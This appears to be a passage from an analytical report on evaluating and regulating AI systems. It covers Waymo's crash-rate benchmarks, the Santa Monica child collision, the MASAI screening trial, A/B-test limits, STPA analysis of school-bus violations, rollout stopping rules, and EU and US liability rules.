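The estimated safety benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes around San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in this gap, and the choice of streets probably explains most of the rest. With the lower figure as the benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would shrink from 90% to 47%. That comparison is too harsh on Waymo, since it includes minor injuries from Waymo's crashes but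 excludes those from human drivers' crashes that were never reported to police. It still suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the 90% figure implies.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares types of crash, which doesn't require the mileage data that few companies publish. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be hit from behind as to hit the vehicle ahead.

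However, a fleet can have a smaller share of turning crashes than human drivers without having a lower rate of them. If human drivers have 20 turning crashes and 80 others, and the fleet has 20 and 180 over the same distance, turning crashes make up 20% of the human drivers' crashes and 10% of the fleet's. The fleet still has just as many turning crashes, and twice as many crashes overall.

Jang also used a language model to classify the crash reports, which the companies write. It assigned the correct crash type in 74% of the cases Jang could check, and its classifications tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded points of contact.

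Both studies found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the difference.

### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the incursions that led California to ban its cars from freeways. It also counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, so it misses cases where a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus, blocks an ambulance or makes another driver swerve into a pole. Police records leave out the same events for human drivers, so the comparison is fair for the crashes it counts. But a robotaxi fleet may cause more of the uncounted events than human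 drivers do, as when robotaxis blocked intersections during San Francisco's power failure.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, and Waymo does not report them separately. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had at most three, because that is its total for serious injuries and deaths combined. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

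The figures also combine many versions of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) points out that each release can change the risk abruptly, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, which is nearly as far as its fleet drove in the first half of 2026. A release that tripled this rate could be in use for months before the increase was clear from the crash figures.

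Rates per mile can also overstate the safety benefit of a taxi service, because taxis drive empty between passengers. If a five-mile trip requires three more miles without a passenger, it reduces injury crashes by 72% compared with a private car, instead of 82%. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the taxi trip probably adds risk. Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit, though at Waymo's current rates, reversing it would take more than five robotaxi miles for every human-driven mile replaced.

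### Whether a human would have hit the child harder

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road from behind the SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

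Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked to below 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the impact with a human driver would have had more than five times as much energy, because the energy rises with the square of the speed.

The human figure comes from a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard in the same situation. The result depends mainly on reaction time. With hard braking, starting to brake about a quarter of a second earlier accounts for the difference between 14 and 6 mph, and software could plausibly react that much faster.

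But the model covers only what happens once the child is in the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to fatal crashes, distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding to one and tests only the response. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand or taken another route.

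The reported speeds support Koopman's argument. If the robotaxi had been going slower than about 16 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²) and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. By a rough calculation, a human driver going about 14 mph would have stopped in time even after taking a full second to react. Approaching 3 mph more slowly would therefore have protected her better than the software's faster reaction did. But a typical driver might not have been going that slowly, and many might have been going faster than 17 mph.

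Roadside measurements of how fast people drive on that block during drop-off could settle that question. Waymo could also start the simulation earlier, when the queue and the school are already in view, and let the simulated driver choose a speed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the company to release its video, which would show what the car could have detected before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and says the investigation will examine whether the car drove cautiously enough.

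Waymo (2026) has since introduced a new model, which it describes as a "careful, competent" human benchmark for avoiding collisions. The model is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). A better model of human reactions will not resolve Koopman's objection unless the simulated driver has a chance to slow down before the child appears.

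### What a randomised trial adds

Waymo's benchmark has to rely on adjustments because road trips were not randomly assigned to its cars or to human drivers. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, assigned women at random, so its two groups differ only in the use of AI and by chance. AI-supported screening found more cancers with fewer readings, but that alone does not prove a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and finding those would only lead to needless treatment.

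A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
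| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if it did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It passed, because the plausible range runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. That range includes no difference, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence by reporting a 12% reduction.

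The rise in sensitivity is more convincing statistically but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here counts only known cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. They might have been diagnosed later, when they were harder to treat, or never. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, which is more often harmless. Longer follow-up would show whether fewer women die.

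Microsoft's diagnostic system has more striking results but much weaker evidence of benefit. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it coordinates a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its ideas after each result. Microsoft tested it on 304 unusually difficult cases from a medical journal. According to a Korean news story, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), it diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet and 22% for those who could not. On a separate set of emergency cases, it scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

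These are large differences, and the system had to gather its evidence step by step instead of receiving a summary. But hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists, whom Microsoft did not test. The journal cases were also all unusual, and somebody had eventually solved each of them. A system good at recognising rare diseases might suggest them too often for ordinary patients with headaches.

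The main gap is that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A study Microsoft has arranged with real patients at a Boston hospital could begin to show this.

Simulation is still useful because it is fast and cheap and can rule out a bad system before it is used on patients. By contrast, the MASAI trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026, a gap long enough for software to go out of date.

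### What an A/B test can and cannot measure

Companies that run recommenders can randomise much more cheaply. In an A/B test, a company shows its current ranking to one random group of users and a new ranking to another, usually for a few weeks, and compares the averages. With a million users in each group, it could detect a rise from 30.0% to 30.2% in the share of users who return the next day.

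A test that compares a company's new ranking with its old one measures only the differences between the two groups of users. If both rankings keep some teenagers awake at night, the test doesn't measure the harm they have in common, because no group goes without a ranking.

An A/B test also misses most effects on creators, because both groups can see their work. Suppose a new ranking halves the plays that little-known musicians get, and the company tries it on 1% of listeners. The musicians lose about 0.5% of their plays, which nobody notices, and the listeners seem satisfied. Once every listener has the new ranking, the musicians lose half their plays and some stop recording. Everyone then has fewer songs to choose from, whichever ranking they get, so later A/B tests will not reveal the loss either.

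When the two groups compete for the same things, a test can also show a benefit that does not exist. Say a theatre has 100 seats, and two equal groups of customers would normally buy 50 each. A new ranking leads one group to buy 60, which leaves 40 for the other. The test shows a 50% advantage, but the theatre has sold no more tickets than before.

Companies can reduce these problems by randomising whole countries, so that musicians with a mainly local audience feel the full effect. But with 40 countries instead of two million users, only large effects will stand out from ordinary variation. Choosing the right measure also helps. The retail experiment detected the fall in sales diversity by looking at everything each group bought, and a comparison of average satisfaction would have missed it.

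### Whether a lower total excuses new kinds of harm

Even a perfect measurement would leave a moral question unanswered, because a new system often hurts different people than the old one would have.

People who judge a system by its total harm argue that the people it saves matter as much as the people it injures, even though nobody can identify those it saved. Nobody knows before a trip whether they will be in a crash, so everyone has a reason to prefer the lower risk. Keeping human drivers is also a choice, and crashes involving them kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths from human driving. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation,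 a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Total injuries can fall while some people become worse off. Suppose crashes in a city injure 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and after a switch to robotaxis they injure 20 occupants and 15 pedestrians. The total has dropped from 100 to 35, but pedestrians, many of whom never ride in the taxis, face 50% more risk. It is hard to justify that added risk to them on the grounds that passengers are safer.

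Waymo's figures don't show a shift of this kind, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen at least as much as injuries in general. Careful drivers probably gain too, because a driver would need less than about a fifth of the average rate of injury crashes to be safer than a Waymo taxi. The objection is stronger in medicine, where software that predicted costs directed help away from Black patients, and in music, where listeners may benefit from a ranking that ruins some musicians.

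Critics can also argue that saving some people does not excuse carelessly injuring others. A surgeon who saves a hundred lives a year is still responsible for leaving a swab inside a patient. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human crash rates used as a benchmark include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet can beat the average without being "safe".

This seems right for any harm that a company could prevent while keeping the service running. Lower total harm is a good reason to allow robotaxis, but they should still not be allowed to pass stopped school buses, because correcting that behaviour sacrifices almost none of the benefit. The choice is harder when the only reliable remedy is to stop part of the service. California's freeway ban protects road crews, but it may also lead some passengers to ride with human drivers instead. To find out whether the ban prevents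 more injuries than it causes, the state would need a crash rate for driverless cars on freeways, which Waymo's published comparison does not yet include.

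## Finding hazards before release and answering for them afterwards

Waymo could measure its crash rate only after its cars had driven millions of miles on public roads. Developers also need to look for hazards before release, while nobody is at risk. They will miss some, so they need ways to notice harm quickly, and courts need rules for deciding who pays for that harm.

### Known and unknown situations

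Car engineers have one safety standard for faults, such as a broken sensor, and another, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), these hazards come from gaps in a specification or limits in how well parts perform. For example, a specification may not mention school buses, or a camera may work as intended and still miss a dark coat at night. The standard also covers remote assistance, so engineers who follow it have to consider what happens if a remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

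Engineers sort situations by whether they have identified them and whether the car copes.

| | The car copes | The car may cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary rain, which engineers have tested | Dense fog, which blinds the cameras |
| Unknown | A parade float that nobody thought of, for which the car stops | A combination of features that nobody tested |

Engineers can address a known hazard by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They look for unknown hazards through analysis and long test drives until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. An update can make their assessment out of date. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, earlier releases already had the feature for keeping out of priority vehicles' way. The feature caused cars to drive past school buses only after the August 2025 update, so a situation that had seemed safe became an unknown hazard.

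*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists four principles that companies can choose from when deciding what risk is acceptable. Under "positive risk balance", the benefits of a system must outweigh any new risks it brings. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", the company must also remove any risk it can at reasonable cost. A fleet that prevented many crashes but passed stopped school buses could satisfy the first principle and fail the second.

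*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that may brake for no reason and cause the car to be hit from behind. The system should brake falsely no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 300 billion miles a year and have 200,000 such collisions, the target is at most one false braking per 1.5 million miles. If test cars drive 4.5 million miles without braking falsely, engineers can be 95% confident that the system meets the target. If it brakes falsely once, they need about 7.1 million miles.

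Tests for fatal crashes take far longer. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 45 million miles in the areas where driverless taxis operate, so a developer would need about 135 million miles without one to show that its cars are no worse. A hundred test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 27 years, and a major software change could make the result obsolete. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten such tests and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes attempts to use computers to generate unknown hazards, including by sampling interactions between features.

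### A hazard analysis of the stopped school bus

Engineers can also look for hazards on paper. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Every part worked, but when customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion set off the devices, and the cars blocked the exits until tow trucks came.

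To apply the method to a driverless car waiting behind a stopped school bus, analysts first name the loss (an injury to a child) and the hazard that could lead to it (the car moving while children may be crossing). They then draw the control structure, in which the planner commands the brakes and motor using information from the perception and prediction software, and a remote assistant can respond to its queries.

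Next they list the planner's commands and ask when each would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities: the command is missing, is given when it should not be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time.

| Command | Missing | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the brakes | The bus's signals are on and the car does not hold | The car holds on a railway crossing | The car holds too late to stop short of the bus | The car releases the brakes while the signals are still on |
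| Move off | The bus has gone and the car still blocks an ambulance | The signals are on | The signals are off but a child is still in the road | Does not apply to a momentary command |

Analysts turn each unsafe case into a constraint. For example, "the planner commands the car to move off while the signals are on" becomes "the planner must not command the car to move off while the signals are on". The constraint refers to the actual signals, so a command to move off while they are on violates it even if the software misread them as off.

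Finally, the analysts ask how the planner could break the constraint. It might have the wrong information because a truck hides the lights or a remote assistant answers incorrectly. Or it might have the right information but follow another rule. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to check whether a system's responsibilities conflict. Here, the planner's responsibility to wait for school buses conflicts with its responsibility to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. STPA requires analysts to consider the worst case, so they could not dismiss this conflict because the prediction software rarely classifies the car as being in the way.

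STPA could therefore have revealed both causes of Waymo's school-bus violations, the clash between features and the assistant's wrong answer. It would not have predicted how often either would happen, or that the August update would make the clash more frequent. Analysts would also have had to think of school buses beforehand, which is much harder than doing so after the recall. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but they teach the method, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

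Learned software makes the last step harder. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps fit engineered parts well but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. *UniSTPA* (2025) reports that most earlier studies of driving covered single modules, not systems in which one network handles everything from sensing to steering. Such a network may have no separate rule about priority vehicles for an analyst to find, but engineers can still test whether the whole car obeys the constraint.

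### Silent running, limited rollouts and stopping rules

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a model receives live data and produces outputs that nobody sees or acts on. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model silently on 10,000 patients. The model would have raised alerts for 800 of them, of whom 90 had sepsis, but staff had already begun treating 60 of those 90 before the alert. The hospital learns that staff would have had to check 800 alerts to get an earlier warning for 30 patients. Because no doctor saw the scores, the scores could not affect treatment and thereby distort later records.

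For the same reason, silent running cannot show how staff would respond to the alerts. It is also less informative for driving and recommendations. If a human driver keeps going where the software would have braked, the recording does not show how the car behind would have reacted. If a music service silently ranks an unknown song first, the test does not show whether listeners would have liked it.

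A limited rollout exposes people to the system, but only a few at first. It works well for finding common problems but can take weeks to reveal rarer ones. Waymo's cars received about one school-bus citation per 1.5 million miles while the fleet was driving two million miles a week. If the company had given the new software to only 5% of its cars, it could have expected one citation in about 15 weeks. Even if the behaviour that led to the citations were ten times as common as the citations themselves, the test cars would have had one incident every week and a half, and someone would have had to connect it with the update.

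Stopping rules set out in advance when a company must suspend or reverse a release. Without them, people who would lose money by stopping often decide whether an incident is serious enough to do so. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use when it knows that its cars are breaking traffic law, and whether outsiders should have a say. When the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had to ask the company whether it had stopped or planned to. Koopman notes that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

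A good rule for stopping a release has to allow for chance. Suppose a company accepts an average of one violation per million miles and stops a release that has three or more in its first million. A release that just meets the target would trigger a stop 8% of the time, and one with five times the violation rate would trigger it 88% of the time. But if the company repeats the check every million miles, the acceptable release has a 57% chance of at least one needless stop within ten million miles. Requiring more violations before a stop would reduce needless stops but let bad releases run for longer.

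### How each field finds out about harm

| | Driverless cars in the US | Medical devices in the US | Large platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of warnings | Crash reports from companies | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Yearly risk assessments and outside audits |
| Control over changes | Companies update freely and recall defects | The FDA can approve a plan for future changes | Platforms assess major new features before launch |
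| What is easy to miss | Dangerous driving without a crash | Missed diagnoses that nobody traces to software | Harm to a minority of users |

Crash reporting is the most developed of these systems, and compulsory and voluntary reporting give very different results. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a database of AI incidents, compiled mainly from news stories, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most four incidents in any month and none in more than half of the months, while the state received up to 22 reports a month. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for delays in news coverage made little difference.

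Many of the collisions that news outlets did not report were probably trivial, so the database may not have missed many injuries. Its larger weakness is that it does not record miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though this could be due to chance.

Mandatory crash reports did not cover the school-bus violations because the cars hit nobody. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, but NHTSA acted only after a news report. Koopman points out that most of the known cases come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta a witness had to report the car. A city without cameras could have had as many violations and recorded almost none.

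Medical device manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. This works when a pump delivers the wrong dose, but a case of sepsis missed by software is harder to catch, because it looks like any other case and the doctor may not know that the software gave a low score. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers found how many cases it missed. Hospitals would find more such errors by regularly comparing scores with final diagnoses than by waiting for reports.

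The FDA handles updates more strictly than road regulators do. Since 2022, US law has let a device manufacturer submit a change-control plan that describes what changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for Waymo's prediction software might have required a test with school buses before each release.

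Platforms face the weakest checks because they largely choose what to look for. The European Commission, for example, accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use that were in the company's own data. Auditors may miss such omissions because the platform pays them and supplies much of the data. Platforms also have no equivalent of a crash count to show how many harmed users an assessment has missed.

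### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product. Liability is without fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

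The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. This test suits unintended consequences well, because a car can meet its specification and still be less safe than that. It is harder to apply to diagnosis. A model advertised as catching 87% of cases is expected to miss 13%, so one missed tumour does not prove a defect. The patient might have to show that the model performed much worse than the manufacturer had led hospitals to expect.

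Such evidence usually belongs to the manufacturer, so claimants can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose it. The court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If proof is excessively difficult, the court may accept that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for a conflict that a routine hazard analysis would have found.

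The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover lost income on its own, so a songwriter cannot claim under it for income lost because a recommender ranks their songs low. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The comparison suits a malfunction better than a diagnostic model that helps most patients and fails a few.

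The AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, not to compensate people for it, and its most relevant duties do not apply yet. For uses it classes as high-risk, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, although the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness does not prevent it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists robot-assisted surgery among its high-risk examples.

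These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that a law passed in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For AI inside regulated products, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

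The same law narrows what counts as a "safety component", one route by which AI becomes high-risk. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, and functions that serve only convenience or efficiency do not qualify. This could leave a gap, since Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of buses existed to help traffic and still overrode a safety rule. (Cars themselves come mostly under separate EU vehicle-approval law.)

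Social-media recommenders are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, assess the risks of their recommenders every year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Users can seek compensation for losses that a breach causes, but the law does not entitle any creator to an audience.

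### Developers or doctors

In the United States, a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis usually sues the doctor or hospital. In October 2026, groups representing health-care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the devices are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA can demand tests and reports from manufacturers, but it cannot decide alone who is responsible, because state courts decide most malpractice claims.

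Incentives support the providers' argument. Suppose 500 hospitals use a model with a flaw that injures two patients a year at each, at a cost of $50,000 per injury, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The fix would save $50 million a year. But if hospitals bear the losses, each would save only $100,000, so none would pay for the fix alone, and the developer would lose nothing by waiting. A doctor who must answer for the software's errors could also be sued either for following its advice or for rejecting it.

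Developers can object that they do not control how hospitals use their products. A hospital may copy another hospital's alert threshold, skip local testing or give staff too little time to check the software's output. If the developer paid for every resulting injury, hospitals would have less reason to be careful. It seems fairest to divide liability by who could have prevented the error, as the Miami jury did when it assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a crash and the driver the rest. A developer would then be liable for a shortcut that no doctor could detect, and a hospital for a threshold it chose without testing. When software acts without a doctor's sign-off, most of the liability should fall on the developer, because there may be no doctor to share it.

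### Whether checks cost more lives than they save

One of Koopman's readers objected that driverless cars may be worth using if they prevent many deaths, even if they do worse in a few rare situations. Extensive checks could then lead to more deaths by delaying a safer system. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers. If robotaxis were ready to replace a billion miles of human driving a year, each year of delay would lead to about 200 more such crashes. A check that took a year would have to prevent more than 200 of these crashes to reduce the total.

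The figure depends on the new system being as safe as its developer hopes, and the checks are meant to establish whether it is. A hospital that ran the first Epic sepsis model for three months without showing doctors its alerts would have lost very little benefit, because the model identified so few patients whom doctors had not already treated. Engineers can also do hazard analysis while they are still building the system, so it need not delay release much.

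The objection is also weaker for updates than for a first release. If a company holds back new software for a month, its cars keep running the old version, and the public misses only the improvements in the new one. Those improvements may be large if the old version has a dangerous defect, so an urgent fix should get a faster check than a routine update.

Suspending part of a robotaxi service can add very few serious crashes. Suppose a city's robotaxis drive five million miles a year, a tenth of them while school buses are picking up or dropping off children. If human drivers took over those 500,000 miles, the city could expect about one more serious crash every ten years. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars violated school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He also notes that only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras did it again, whereas Waymo's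 cars continued after two attempted fixes. Suspending service at those times until the company could show that a fix worked would have been justified if it prevented more than one serious injury to a child per decade.
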